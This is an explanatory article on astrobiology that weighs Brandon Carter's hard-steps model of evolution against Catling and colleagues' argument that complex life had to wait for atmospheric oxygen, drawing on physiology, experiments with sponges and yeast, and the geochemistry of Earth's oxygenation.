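# Catling's oxygenation time and the hard-steps explanation of late complex life

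## Carter's argument and the oxygen alternative

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Microbes have lived on it for most of that time, large animals only for the last 600 million years or so, and humans for well under a million. The Sun is slowly brightening and will eventually make the planet too hot for plants and animals. Recent timing models put Earth's habitable lifetime, the period during which it can support complex life, at about 5.5 to 6 billion years, which means that at least three-quarters of it had passed when humans appeared.

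This late arrival has two competing explanations. The physicist Brandon Carter (1983) argued in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* that evolution had to get past one or two very improbable steps, and that on the few planets where it succeeds it tends to succeed late. David Catling, Christopher Glein, Kevin Zahnle and Christopher McKay (2005) argued in *Why O2 is required by complex life on habitable planets* that animal-like life needs abundant free oxygen, and that Earth's atmosphere took about 3.9 billion years to accumulate it. If Carter is right, astronomers should expect beings like us to be extremely rare even on planets as favourable as ours, whereas if the main obstacle is a long wait, such beings may evolve on a planet with enough time.

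### Carter's three options

Carter compared the roughly 4 billion years that evolution on Earth took to produce a scientific civilisation with the about 10 billion years for which the Sun burns hydrogen steadily. The two times agree to within a factor not far from two. Carter saw no reason for this, because the pace of evolution depends on the complexity of living things and the lifetime of a star depends on the weakness of gravity.

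He then asked how long evolution would take, on average, to produce intelligent observers if nothing cut it short. Biologists have no way to calculate this intrinsic time, so Carter compared the possibilities that it is much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, about equal to it, or much longer.

Carter found near-equality the least plausible option. It would require two unrelated quantities to coincide by luck, and he would consider it only if evidence turned up against both alternatives. He also rejected a short intrinsic time because of when we arrived. If evolution typically needed, say, 100 million years, observers would normally find themselves on a young planet orbiting a young star. The Earth and Sun are not young, and Carter found it "hard to think of any particular reason" why we should have arrived so long after the expected time.

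That left an intrinsic time much longer than the Sun's life. To reconcile this with evolution having produced observers on Earth with billions of years to spare, Carter invoked a selection effect, an instance of what he had earlier named the anthropic principle. Observers can exist only where they evolved before their star died. On nearly all planets, evolution never gets that far. Among the rare exceptions, taking several billion years is unremarkable, whereas finishing very early would take even more luck. Carter compared this to setting a mousetrap in a barn that is losing grain. The trap will catch a mouse whether or not rats are the main culprits, so catching one is weak evidence about which animal eats most of the grain.

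Civilisations are therefore very rare. Carter thought it plausible that the intrinsic time is ten billion times the Sun's lifetime, which alone would make ours the only civilisation in the Galaxy.

The argument works by elimination, so it is only as strong as the case against the options it discards. Carter called the result "rather strong evidence" and admitted that it could not be watertight. By his own arithmetic, fast evolution was worth considering. A trait that gives a breeding advantage of one per cent can spread through a large population within a few thousand generations, which for humans means less than 100,000 years. He estimated that evolution had taken many tens of thousands of times longer than it would have needed under strong, steady selection towards the present outcome. He attributed the difference to selection having no steady direction. Natural selection favours whatever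 helps at the moment, and surroundings keep changing, so over long periods the path towards any particular result is close to random.

### Hard steps

This picture of an erratic path led Carter to a simple model in which evolution must pass through a number of steps, each with a fixed chance of happening per unit of time. A step is easy if its expected waiting time is much shorter than the habitable lifetime, and hard ("critical" in Carter's 1983 paper) if it is much longer. He expected eyes to evolve quickly because even crude light sensors are useful almost anywhere. Wings seemed harder to him, since a rudimentary wing is usually a burden.

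Whether a step is hard depends on the time available. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, gave the example of rolling two sixes in a row with an ordinary die. This takes 42 throws on average, so it is easy for someone with hundreds of throws. Someone with only a dozen throws has about a one in four chance, which already makes the task hard by Carter's definition.

If a step happens at a low rate λ, its chance of happening within a time T is 1 − e^(−λT), which is very nearly λT. The chance of completing n such steps is then proportional to T^n, where the exponent n is the hard-steps power. Requiring the steps to occur in a fixed order reduces the chance by a constant factor but doesn't change the exponent. Doubling the time available makes success 4 times as likely with two hard steps, and 64 times as likely with six. The same model is used outside astrobiology, and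 *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) traces it to work on cancer in 1953. In cancer the steps are mutations, the data confirm the power law, and researchers sometimes use it to estimate how many hard mutations a tumour needed.

A second formula gives the timing. Take only the lucky planets, those that complete all n hard steps within a habitable lifetime T. On these planets the steps spread out evenly on average:

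mean time of step m = m × T / (n + 1)

With a habitable lifetime of 6 billion years and three hard steps, the mean times of the steps are 1.5, 3 and 4.5 billion years on planets where all of them happen in time, which leaves 1.5 billion years. With five hard steps, the mean times are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 billion years. These times don't depend on how hard each step is, so on such planets a step with an expected wait of a trillion years occurs no later on average than one with an expected wait of 100 billion.

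These are averages, and the scatter around them is wide. The probability density for the last step falling at time t is n × t^(n−1) / T^n. For an arrival at 4.5 billion years out of 6, this gives relative likelihoods of 1.0 for one hard step, 1.7 for three or four, 1.4 for six and 1.1 for eight. So our date of arrival alone barely distinguishes one hard step from eight, and a firmer estimate of n also requires the dates of earlier events.

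### Why the estimates rose

In 1983 Carter used the Sun's full 10 billion years as the habitable lifetime. A single hard step would then occur at 5 billion years on average, close to when we actually appeared, and two would finish at 6.7 billion. The fit got steadily worse with three or more, so he settled on one or two. This surprised him, because the apparent regularity of progress in the fossil record had led him to expect many. He suggested that the two steps might be the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". He also noted that the number could be larger if Earth's climate were to fail long before the Sun did, because we would then have arrived much nearer the end of the habitable period than he had assumed.

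Later climate research suggested the same. As the Sun brightens, the weathering of rocks draws carbon dioxide out of the air, and in 1992 Ken Caldeira and James Kasting estimated that within about a billion years too little would remain for most plants. Carter accepted this in 2007 and, using a habitable lifetime of about 6 billion years, now put n between four and eight. He thought six was perhaps the best fit but warned against taking the exact number too seriously. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) gives three to six for a lifetime of 5 to 6 billion years.

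The estimated number of hard steps, n, depends on how much longer the biosphere will last. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, show that if our arrival was the last hard step and came at its average time, n equals the time elapsed divided by the time remaining. Counting from the first liquid water, 4.4 billion years have passed, so with 1 billion left, n is about 4.4. But Graham and colleagues also modelled plant growth, weathering and climate together, and found that if weathering responds only weakly to temperature, land plants could last up to 1.86 billion years more, which would lower n to about 2.4. Their least favourable case leaves half a billion years, which would raise n to nearly nine.

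The estimated number of hard steps in our past therefore depends largely on a forecast of how long plants will survive. Graham and colleagues point out that this number is also a poor guide to how rare we are, because even a single hard step can be arbitrarily improbable.

### A reason for delay

All of this follows only if Carter was right to dismiss fast evolution, which he did because he could think of nothing that would have delayed it. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, reply that people who study the Earth's past find reasons for a delay "not hard at all" to think of. In their view, Carter treated the planet as unchanging, when its surface has changed radically, largely because of life. Each step might evolve readily once conditions allow it, but those conditions might take billions of years to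 arise.

Catling and his co-authors had given a specific reason of this kind twenty years earlier. They defined complex life as actively mobile, multicellular organisms about 0.1 to 1 metre in size, with specialised anatomy. They argued from the chemistry of energy and from body size that such organisms need plentiful free oxygen on any planet, and set the requirement at about 10,000 pascals, roughly half the amount in today's air. They called the time a planet takes to reach that level its oxygenation time. Earth's was about 3.9 billion years, which accounts for most of the time before animals appeared. They concluded that oxygenation probably limits how soon complex life can evolve on other planets too. A short-lived star might die before its planet had enough oxygen, so planets around long-lived stars would be better places to look.

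J. R. Nursall had already proposed a connection between oxygen and animals in 1959. Preston Cloud developed the idea over the following decades, and Andrew Knoll in 1985 and McKay in 1996 discussed it in relation to life on other planets.

The 2005 paper bears directly on Carter's argument but discusses it only in one short passage. There, Catling and his co-authors object that Carter neglected how life and its environment evolve together, and that the fossil record does not support his two steps. The first objection is the central one, because it implies that there was a reason for the delay after all. The second is weaker, since Carter had offered the genetic code and the human brain only as examples, and as steps towards a scientific civilisation, not towards animals. It does have some force against the genetic code, as Carter granted. In 2007 he cited the 2005 paper when he accepted that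 apparent traces of very early bacteria count against a scheme in which the origin of life is the first of just two hard steps, because life seems to have started too soon for that.

Catling and his co-authors do not address the statistics, the three options or the selection effect, and their position does not rule out hard steps. Nearly all the oxygen in the air comes from oxygenic photosynthesis, the kind that splits water, and they leave open how probable its evolution was. They also grant that complex life had to wait for eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus and usually mitochondria. Watson regards both innovations as good candidates for hard steps. Complex life on a planet could therefore require two very unlikely innovations as well as a long wait for oxygen.

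A version of Carter's original puzzle also applies to the oxygen account. An oxygenation time of 3.9 billion years is of the same order as the Sun's lifetime, though the chemistry of rocks and air has no obvious connection with the burning of hydrogen. Selection can explain why we do not live on a planet whose oxygenation time was too long, but not why Earth's was not far shorter. On most Earth-like planets, oxygenation may take much longer than the life of the star. Observers should then find a near match on their own planet, but complex life would again be rare. The match could also be luck. A wait of 3.9 billion years in a window of about 6 billion is a mild coincidence, much easier to accept than the ones that troubled cosmologists.

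Carter replies to the oxygen argument in his 2007 article. He supposes that lack of oxygen counts as an outside restriction, so that the favourable period began less than a billion years ago. If 5 billion years of sunlight remained, we would have arrived early in that period, and the estimated number of hard steps would drop to zero. If only about 1 billion years remain, the period is about 2 billion years long and we arrived near its middle, which restores his first estimate of one or two hard steps. This is weak evidence for even one hard step, because ordinary evolution from early animals to humans, with no improbable steps, could also have taken half of such a short period.

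Carter doubted that astrophysics could explain why oxygen rose so late. He preferred to follow the palaeontologist J. William Schopf in treating the rise as part of biological evolution, with more advanced organisms burying more carbon and so leaving more oxygen in the air. On this reading, the oxygen increase was itself a hard step, or the immediate consequence of one, and the formula should again use the full 5 to 6 billion years. But if oxygen took hundreds of millions of years to build up after the organisms responsible had evolved, that lag was a separate delay, which Carter's model does not include.

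## Evidence from chemistry and physiology that complex life needs oxygen

A long wait for oxygen can explain the late arrival of complex life only if complex life needs a lot of oxygen. To show that it does, Catling and his co-authors compared oxygen with other oxidants, estimated what food chains could support without it, and calculated how far it can diffuse into a body. Their case is strong for large, active animals but much weaker for the earliest animals, because later experiments have shown that some simple animals can live on very little oxygen.

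### Oxygen compared with other oxidants

Animals get energy by passing electrons from food to an oxidant, a substance that readily accepts them. Catling and his co-authors ranked the elements by the energy released per mole of electrons. Fluorine releases 297 kilojoules, chlorine 131, oxygen 119, nitrogen 26 and sulphur 14.

Fluorine and chlorine are stronger oxidants than oxygen, but neither could build up in the air of a planet with water and life. Weak bonds hold their molecules together, so they react with almost anything. Fluorine reacts with water, and reacts violently with organic matter. Chlorine dissolves in water to form acids, including the active ingredient of bleach. Oxygen molecules have a much stronger bond and react slowly at ordinary temperatures, which is why wood can sit in air for years until something lights it. Oxygen can therefore accumulate, and organisms with the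 right enzymes can still use it.

Oxidants dissolved in water are a more serious alternative, because many microbes already respire them. Nitrate yields nearly as much energy as oxygen, but it is scarce in seawater. Microbes make most of it by oxidising ammonia with free oxygen, so a planet without oxygen would probably have little nitrate. Sulphate is plentiful in today's ocean but yields only a small fraction of the energy that oxygen does.

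The geophysicist Norman Sleep (2005), in *Cutting Anthropic Knots and the Rise of O2*, agreed that sulphate provides too little energy for constant activity, but pointed out that animals are not constantly active. An animal could store sulphate in its cells, perhaps as solid calcium sulphate, and use it when it needed to move. It would still have to get rid of the resulting sulphide, much as we get rid of carbon dioxide. The store would help supply oxidant, but it would not increase the energy the animal gets from each unit of food.

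### Food chains without oxygen

A cell can make about 31 molecules of ATP, its main energy carrier, from one molecule of glucose with oxygen, but typically makes only 2 without it. Catling and his co-authors put the resulting growth efficiency, the share of food that an organism turns into new tissue, at about 60% with oxygen and 10% without. The difference compounds along a food chain. If each organism ate everything produced at the level below, about a fifth of the original material would remain after three steps at 60% efficiency, compared with a thousandth at 10%.

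They made this more precise with a biomass-spectrum model, which predicts how the number of organisms falls with body mass when larger organisms eat smaller ones. Numbers are proportional to mass to the power −x, where

x = 0.75 − 1 + (√(1 + 8G) − 1) / (2G)

and G is the growth efficiency. If G were 1, so that feeding wasted nothing, x would be 0.75. As G approaches zero, x rises towards 1.75 and large organisms become much rarer.

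The model uses lower efficiencies than the 60% and 10% above. With G = 0.3 for life with oxygen, x is 1.16, and with G = 0.075 for life without oxygen, x is 1.52. The 2005 paper gives these exponents as about −1.1 and −1.5. Biologists observe an exponent close to −1 in aquatic life.

An organism 200 micrometres long has about a million times the mass of one 2 micrometres long. The larger organism is a million times rarer with the observed exponent of −1, and a billion times rarer with the predicted exponent of −1.5. This thousandfold difference somewhat overstates the model's result because it compares an observed exponent with a predicted one. Using the formula for both gives a difference of about 140 times.

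The argument implies that large anaerobic predators would be very rare, but it doesn't give a maximum size. It also doesn't apply to an organism that absorbs dissolved sugar and doesn't eat other organisms. Catling and his co-authors supported the argument by observing that anaerobic organisms on Earth don't get more complex than filaments of cells in single file. Norman Sleep suggests another reason for the absence of large anaerobic organisms. Since animals arose, waters with little or no oxygen have been local and short-lived, so animals adapted to them have had nowhere to live for long. He gives the example of *Elrathia kingii*, a trilobite that lived in oxygen-poor water in what is now Utah and turned out to be an evolutionary dead end. If such waters were common and oxygen-rich ones rare, he argues, we would probably be adapted to low oxygen.

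### How far oxygen can diffuse

Even with oxygen in the surroundings, an animal has to get it to its cells. Take a spherical animal with no lungs, gills or blood, whose tissue consumes oxygen at a rate M per unit of volume. Let P be the oxygen pressure outside and K a measure of how easily oxygen passes through tissue. In a sphere of radius r, the pressure at the centre is P − Mr²/(6K). The largest sphere whose centre still gets oxygen is the one for which this equals zero, so

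maximum radius = √(6KP/M)

Catling and his co-authors calculated that animals relying on diffusion have a maximum radius of about 1.8 millimetres at today's oxygen level and 0.18 millimetres at 1% of it. At 0.1 PAL (a tenth of the present atmospheric level), the formula gives 0.57 millimetres, or a body just over a millimetre across. This agrees with their threshold of about 0.1 PAL for millimetre-sized animals of this kind.

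Larger animals need a circulatory system. Blood carries oxygen quickly, but the oxygen must first enter through the skin or gills, and as a body grows, its demand for oxygen rises faster than its surface area. Catling and colleagues estimated that centimetre-sized animals with a circulatory system need between 0.1 and 1 PAL of oxygen. Their requirement of 10,000 pascals, or about 0.5 PAL, falls within that range. This figure is rough, and the same argument would allow one several times lower.

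The threshold also depends on an animal's metabolic rate and shape. By the formula, an animal whose tissue consumed oxygen a hundred times more slowly could be ten times as wide. A thin sheet can be any length, since no cell is far from the surface. *Dickinsonia*, a flat, soft-bodied animal of the Ediacaran period (635 to 541 million years ago), could grow to more than a metre. *A tectonically driven Ediacaran oxygenation event* cites estimates that such animals needed only 0.01 to 0.06 PAL. High oxygen is therefore necessary for thick, active bodies, but not for all large ones.

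Technology may need even more oxygen than complex life does. In *The oxygen bottleneck for technospheres*, Amedeo Balbi and Adam Frank (2023) argued that a technological civilisation needs open fires, especially for working metal, and that these require air with at least 18% oxygen. Today's air has 21%. Fire depends more on the proportion of oxygen than on its pressure, because the other gases carry heat away, so fires could be hard to light even on a planet with enough oxygen to breathe.

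Oxygen is essential to complex organisms on Earth, but it also threatens them because it forms reactive oxygen species, which damage cells (Lingam 2020, *Implications of Abiotic Oxygen Buildup for Earth-like Complex Life*). Organisms therefore had to evolve defences before they could make full use of it. This toxicity means that oxygen is not purely beneficial, but it is a weak objection to the 2005 argument, because large animals cope with the damage and any other oxidant that released as much energy would probably be dangerous too. Toxicity is more relevant as an upper limit on oxygen levels. Lingam's simple model of oxygen sources and sinks suggests that planets receiving at least ten times as much X-ray and extreme ultraviolet radiation as Earth might be unable to support complex life.

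### Sponges at low oxygen

The diffusion limit hardly constrains sponges, because water channels run through their bodies and keep nearly every cell in contact with seawater. Sponges and comb jellies are the two candidates for the first group to branch off from all other animals, so biologists use sponges as stand-ins for the earliest animals.

In *Oxygen requirements of the earliest animals*, Mills, Ward and colleagues (2014) found that the sponge *Halichondria panicea* survived for 24 days at 3 to 4% of the present oxygen level, and kept breathing and filtering water while the level cycled between 0.5 and 4%. Daniel Mills, later the lead author of the 2025 reassessment of hard steps, and his colleagues concluded that a rise in oxygen may not have triggered the origin of animals.

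Mills and Sperling (2022), in *Marine sponges in the once and future ocean*, review later experiments by Valerio Micaroni and colleagues on four other sponge species. Two Atlantic species spent seven days at 41, 19 or 6% of normal oxygen, and 71 of the 72 animals survived. Two New Zealand species spent twelve days at 5 or 1.6%. All survived at 5%, but at 1.6%, 8 of the 15 *Polymastia croceus* died, while the other New Zealand species had no deaths. At 5 to 6%, three of the four species respired at their usual rate, which suggests that they were not just slowing down to wait for better conditions. Another sponge, *Tethya wilhelma*, kept respiring at 0.25%, and Mills, Francis and colleagues (2018), in *The last common ancestor of animals lacked the HIF pathway*, infer that the earliest animals could have done the same.

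These experiments lasted days or weeks, so they do not show that a population could grow and reproduce at those oxygen levels. The sponges' resident microbes might also help them. Strehlow, Schuster and colleagues found that some sponges tolerate prolonged periods with no oxygen, but found no clear sign that either the sponges or their microbes increased anaerobic respiration.

Sponge tissue encounters these conditions even in well-aerated water. Kumala, Thomsen and Canfield (2026), in *Oxygen regulation in the earliest animals*, grew small sponges on a transparent oxygen-sensing film and imaged them for three to four days. When *Halichondria panicea* contracted and stopped the flow through its channels, the centre of its base ran out of oxygen for up to 4.5 hours. These episodes recurred in all four *Halichondria* studied. A second species lost oxygen more briefly and over smaller areas,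 but the comparison is tentative because the study included only four animals of the first species and two of the second.

Catling's definition of complex life excludes sponges because they stay in one place and have no specialised organs. Evidence from more active animals supports his claim that complex life needs oxygen. *Oxygen and animals in Earth history* (Knoll and Sperling, 2014) reports that animals thrive in parts of today's ocean where oxygen is only 1 to 3% of the present level, but most are tiny and lack skeletons, and carnivores are rare or absent. Fish and crustaceans die at oxygen levels that sponges survive. *Oxygenation, Life, and the Planetary System during Earth's Middle History* likewise distinguishes the first animals, which may have needed very little oxygen, from later ones whose bodies and behaviour required higher and more stable levels.

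It is unclear how much more oxygen large animals and carnivores need than the minimum for animal life. Knoll and Sperling suspect that the levels they needed were "perhaps not especially higher". If so, 0.5 PAL is too high a threshold, and a planet could be ready for complex life well before its oxygenation time by the 2005 definition. They also discuss Nicholas Butterfield's proposal that animals helped to raise the oxygen level by filtering bacteria from the sea and packing waste into pellets that sank quickly. In that case, animal evolution would have caused some of the rise in oxygen, though the rise could still have made larger and more active animals possible afterwards.

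### Animals with no oxygen

Biologists have long known of animals that go without oxygen for a time. *Metazoans of redoxcline sediments in Mediterranean deep-sea hypersaline anoxic basins* mentions mussels, which close their shells at low tide, and tapeworms, which spend much of their lives in the nearly oxygen-free gut. Catling and his co-authors argued that such animals still need oxygen at some stage of their life cycle.

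Five years later, Danovaro, Dell'Anno and colleagues (2010) reported a possible exception in *The first metazoa living in permanently anoxic conditions*. They described three new species of Loricifera, animals less than a millimetre long, from the L'Atalante basin in the deep Mediterranean, where a layer of dense brine has kept oxygen out of the sediments for about 50,000 years. They found 75 to 701 of the animals per square metre, some carrying eggs, along with shed outer coverings that suggested growth.

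Dead animals can keep their shape for a long time in such mud, so the team also looked for signs of life by injecting a radioactive amino acid into undisturbed sediment. After four hours, the loriciferans had taken up significantly more of it than loriciferans killed beforehand, with an average reading of 93 compared with 53. Electron microscopy showed no mitochondria in their cells, but it did show structures resembling hydrogenosomes, which some single-celled organisms use to make energy without oxygen.

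Joan Bernhard and colleagues later investigated the same basin, but *The challenge of proving the existence of metazoan life* notes that they had technical difficulties sampling the bottom sediments. The claim still needs independent confirmation. If it is right, the 2005 reply was too sweeping, and a very small animal can complete its life without oxygen. That would not show that a large, active animal could do the same. Nor would it show that animals could have originated without oxygen, because loriciferans probably descend from ancestors that breathed it.

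### Yeast selected for size

Sponges and loriciferans show what oxygen levels living animals tolerate. In *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity*, Bozdag, Libby and colleagues (2021) used "snowflake" yeast to test how oxygen affects the evolution of larger bodies. They deleted a gene so that new cells stayed attached to their parents and formed clusters. Each day they let the clusters grow, then let them settle in a tube for four minutes and kept those at the bottom. This favoured large clusters, which sink faster. They ran 20 populations for 145 days, or about 800 generations.

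| How the yeast got energy | Oxygen available for respiration | Change in average size |
|---|---|---|
| Fermentation only | None | +93% |
| Respiration only | About 24% of present level | +9%, not statistically significant |
| Fermentation and respiration | About 25% | +37% |
| Respiration only | About 72% | +97% |

The clusters grew large with no usable oxygen or with plenty of it, but stayed smaller with a moderate amount. When oxygen is limited, it reaches only the outer cells, which then grow faster than the inner ones. Small clusters have a larger share of their cells near the surface, and the growth they gain from this outweighs the large clusters' advantage of sinking quickly. To check this, the team engineered small and large clusters and let them compete. The large ones won without oxygen and at high oxygen, and the small ones won at moderate levels.

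These percentages do not apply to animals. Yeast consumes oxygen so quickly that, with the values in the team's model, oxygen penetrates less than 40 micrometres even at today's level, compared with the 1.8 millimetres that Catling and his co-authors calculated for animal tissue. For simple organisms in general, oxygen suppresses the evolution of larger bodies in the model at between 0.0001 and 1% of its present level. Another possible reason for the long wait is therefore that, until oxygen became plentiful, having a little was worse for the evolution of large bodies than having none.

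Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues (2023), in *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, continued the selection for 600 days and found a larger contrast. All five fermenting populations evolved clusters visible to the naked eye, which grew from about 100 cells to about 450,000. The populations that could use oxygen, at about 24% of the present level, became only about six times larger and stayed microscopic. The long experiment had no high-oxygen group, so it doesn't show how plentiful oxygen would have affected cluster size over the same period.

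The fermenting clusters also outgrew the usual diffusion limit for nutrients, which is about 50 micrometres for yeast. In *Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast*, Narayanasamy, Bingham and colleagues (2025) traced this growth to a flow that the yeast creates. The yeast turns dense sugar solution into lighter products, and the lighter fluid rises and draws in fresh solution from the sides. When the researchers turned the chamber upside down, the flow reversed. Dead clusters, small clusters and clusters without sugar produced no flow. So a body with no heart or blood vessels can sometimes get circulation from physics alone, though in this case the flow carried sugar and depended on a rich supply of it.

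These results contradict the idea that anaerobic life cannot get beyond single-file filaments. They are much weaker evidence against the food-chain argument, because the researchers fed the yeast sugar and it had no need to hunt. The experiment was also not oxygen-free, because the fermenting yeast grew in ordinary air. It could not respire, but yeast uses small amounts of oxygen to build its membranes. The clusters also had no specialised organs and could not move themselves.

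Plentiful oxygen may also not be enough for complex life. Bozdag and his co-authors note that large, sturdy bodies generally need specialised cells too, and oxygen doesn't guarantee that these will evolve. Sleep proposed testing this against Earth's history. If oxygen stayed low until just before animals appeared, the 2005 hypothesis is probably right. If it had already reached levels that low-oxygen animals tolerate by about 1.8 billion years ago, then animals took more than a billion years to appear despite having enough oxygen, probably because the genes that control different cell types had not yet evolved. Mills and Sperling point out that the oxygen levels traditionally estimated for that period, 1 to 10% of the present level, would have been enough for sponges.

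## Evidence from rocks and planets on how long oxygenation takes

Geologists know roughly when oxygen rose on Earth but disagree about why it took billions of years. For other planets there are only models.

### The oxygen budget

Oxygenic photosynthesis uses sunlight to split water. The oxygen escapes into the surroundings, and the hydrogen combines with carbon dioxide to make organic matter. When that matter decays or is eaten, the reaction runs in reverse and uses up the same amount of oxygen. The air therefore gains oxygen permanently only when sediment buries some of the organic carbon before this happens, which leaves one oxygen molecule for each buried carbon atom.

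Volcanoes counteract this gain by emitting hydrogen, carbon monoxide and other reduced gases, which readily give up electrons and so react with oxygen. Iron and sulphur in fresh rock also consume oxygen. Oxygen accumulates only once burial supplies it faster than these sinks remove it.

*Waiting for O2* (Zahnle and Catling, 2014) estimates that carbon is now buried at about 10^13 moles a year, fast enough to produce all the oxygen in today's air in 4 million years. Oxygenation could have taken billions of years only if burial was much slower in the past or if sinks consumed nearly all the oxygen it produced.

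### Why the wait was long

Weaker burial of organic carbon is the less promising explanation. Photosynthesis takes up the lighter isotope of carbon more readily, so the isotope ratio in limestone indicates how much organic carbon was being buried when the limestone formed. Limestones between 2.22 and 2.06 billion years old suggest a huge burst of burial, but over Earth's history as a whole, organic carbon burial has stayed at roughly a fifth of the carbon that volcanoes emit.

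Stronger sinks are more plausible, but the early Earth's greater volcanic activity alone does not explain them. Volcanoes also emit carbon dioxide, and if life always buries a fifth of that carbon, more eruptions increase both the supply and the consumption of oxygen. The gases must therefore have become less reducing. One proposal is that as continents grew, more eruptions came from volcanoes on land, whose gases consume less oxygen than those from undersea volcanoes. Another is that the mantle, the rock layer that feeds volcanoes, slowly became more oxidised.

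In 2014 Zahnle and Catling thought the mantle proposal had fallen from favour, because the upper mantle seemed unchanged for 3.8 billion years. Newer measurements revived it, and Catling, Kadoya and colleagues (2019) used them in *Atmospheric redox evolution and life* to estimate the ratio of oxygen sources to fast-acting sinks through time. The ratio passes 1 about 2.4 billion years ago, when oxygen rose. The researchers already knew that date, so the match is more a check on the explanation than a prediction.

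Zahnle and Catling's own explanation is that hydrogen escaped to space. Before oxygen was plentiful, microbes would have turned much of the organic matter from photosynthesis into methane. The methane rose into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light helped break it up, and much of its hydrogen left the planet. The result is the same as splitting water and losing the hydrogen. The oxygen left behind, unlike oxygen from carbon burial, cannot be lost when erosion exposes buried carbon.

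The rate of escape depends on how much hydrogen reaches the stratosphere:

hydrogen lost (moles of H₂ per year) = 5.7 × 10^15 × f

Here f is the fraction of the stratosphere made up of hydrogen and hydrogen-bearing gases, with methane counted twice because it carries twice as much hydrogen as H₂. Today f is about 7 parts per million, and Earth loses a layer of water about 1 metre deep per billion years. With methane at 1,000 parts per million, a plausible level for air without oxygen, the loss would be about 400 metres per billion years. Zahnle and Catling estimate that this loss would oxidise the continents to their present state in about 300 million years.

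The rocks offer some support for hydrogen escape. Iron in the continents' old basalts has taken up about 20 × 10^20 moles of oxygen, but all the organic carbon buried in the continents accounts for only 12 × 10^20. The rest must have come from another source. Hydrogen escape would explain the difference, but Zahnle and Catling admit that organic carbon that sank into the mantle and never came back would too. They wrote the essay for a symposium that asked speakers to take opposing sides, and they warn that it is not an even-handed review.

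Their 300 million years also covers only part of the 3.9-billion-year oxygenation time. It fits the gap of 200 to 700 million years that they find between the first oxygenic photosynthesis and the Great Oxidation Event. The oxygenation time also includes the period before photosynthesis evolved and more than a billion years of low oxygen after the event.

### The rises in oxygen and the fossils

The best evidence for the Great Oxidation Event comes from sulphur. In air with almost no oxygen, ultraviolet light acting on sulphur gases leaves an unusual mix of isotopes in sediments. This signature disappears from the rock record about 2.45 billion years ago, though that date could be off by up to about 100 million years. Rust-red sediments, which need oxygen to form, appear on land about 2.32 billion years ago.

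Models suggest that the change was abrupt because it sped itself up. *Possible favored Great Oxidation Event scenario on exoplanets around M-Stars* (Jaziri, Carrasco and Charnay, 2026) uses a model in which rising oxygen produces ozone, which blocks the ultraviolet light that drives the reaction between oxygen and methane. This slows the reaction, so more oxygen remains to make ozone.

| Billion years ago | Oxygen, compared with today | Life |
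|---|---|---|
| Before 2.45 | Below 0.001% | Microbes, with possible chemical traces from 3.7 |
| 2.45 to 2.0 | Rises above 0.001%, perhaps to 10% for a time | Microbes |
| 2.0 to 0.8 | Usually put at 1 to 10%, possibly 0.05 to 1% | Oldest eukaryote fossils, 1.67 to 1.63; oldest fossils from a living eukaryote group, 1.06 to 1.03 |
| 0.8 to 0.54 | Unstable and rising | Large Ediacaran animals from about 0.6 |
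| 0.54 to 0.42 | Still unstable | Many animal groups appear in the Cambrian |
| Since 0.42 to 0.40 | Close to today's level | Large animals throughout; humans at the very end |

Recent reviews have not settled how much oxygen there was between the two main rises, which came about 2.4 billion and 0.8 to 0.6 billion years ago. Mills and colleagues give both ranges in the table. *Dearth of Photosynthetically Active Radiation Suggests No Complex Life* (Soliz and Welsh, 2026) describes levels that fluctuated between a few thousandths and a few per cent of today's.

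This uncertainty matters most for the first animals. If the higher estimates are right, the air had enough oxygen for sponges hundreds of millions of years before animals appear in the fossil record, and something other than oxygen delayed them. If the lower estimates are right, oxygen may have stayed near or below the minimum of 0.1 to 1% that Mills and colleagues give for simple animals, and these animals could have evolved soon after oxygen rose.

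The record is a little clearer for eukaryotes. Mills and colleagues estimate that eukaryotes needed between 0.001 and 0.4% of today's oxygen to evolve. The air has probably held that much since the Great Oxidation Event, but the oldest known eukaryote fossils are some 700 million years younger than that event. Eukaryotes could be older than their fossils, but if the fossils are a fair guide, oxygen explains why eukaryotes did not evolve earlier than 2.4 billion years ago but not the rest of the delay.

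Large animals appeared well before the latest rise in oxygen, which is a problem for the oxygenation time. The 2005 paper sets the threshold at about half of today's oxygen level, and Mills and colleagues conclude that the air did not reliably hold that much until 420 to 400 million years ago. That would make the oxygenation time about 4.1 billion years. Either the animals used earlier, temporary peaks in oxygen, which Mills and colleagues think possible, or the threshold is too high.

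It is also unclear whether oxygen rose before complex life evolved. Watson suggests that life caused the upheavals before the Ediacaran. In this account, algae and fungi formed partnerships like today's lichens, spread over the land and broke down its rocks. This drew carbon dioxide out of the air and brought on severe ice ages, which spurred further evolution. If eukaryotes also helped cause the second rise in oxygen, its date depended on biological evolution as well as geology, which is close to what Carter argued in 2007.

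### Steps without outside triggers

Oxygen could have risen in stages without a special event to set off each one. Alcott, Mills and Poulton (2019), in *Stepwise Earth oxygenation is an inherent property of global biogeochemical cycling*, built a computer model of the carbon, oxygen and phosphorus cycles. Feedbacks within these cycles produced three separate rises in oxygen, like those recorded in rocks. (This is Benjamin Mills of the University of Leeds, not Daniel Mills, who led the reassessment of hard steps.)

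The University of Leeds' *Breathing new life into Earth's oxygen debate* explains that the feedbacks centre on phosphorus. Photosynthesis in the sea needs phosphorus, and sediments tend to release more of it under oxygen-free water than under oxygenated water. A slow change can therefore have little effect for a long time and then quickly shift the ocean and air into a new state.

According to ZME Science, Poulton concluded that a level of oxygen fit for complex life "was inevitable" once oxygen-producing microbes had evolved. This is good evidence that the later rises in oxygen did not each require a separate lucky event. It is weaker evidence about how long oxygenation takes, because the rises result from a gradual oxidation of the planet's surface, and its speed depends on things like volcanic gases and hydrogen escape. The model also assumes photosynthesis from the start, so it doesn't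 test whether the evolution of photosynthesis was a hard step.

### Was oxygen the bottleneck?

Even with perfect dates for oxygen and fossils, a match in time on a single planet could not show that a lack of oxygen had held back complex life. Nutrients, temperature, land area and the productivity of the sea all changed over the same billions of years, and any of them could have been the last obstacle. Observers who breathe oxygen will also always find that it became plentiful before they appeared, whether most of the time was spent waiting for oxygen or for some improbable mutation.

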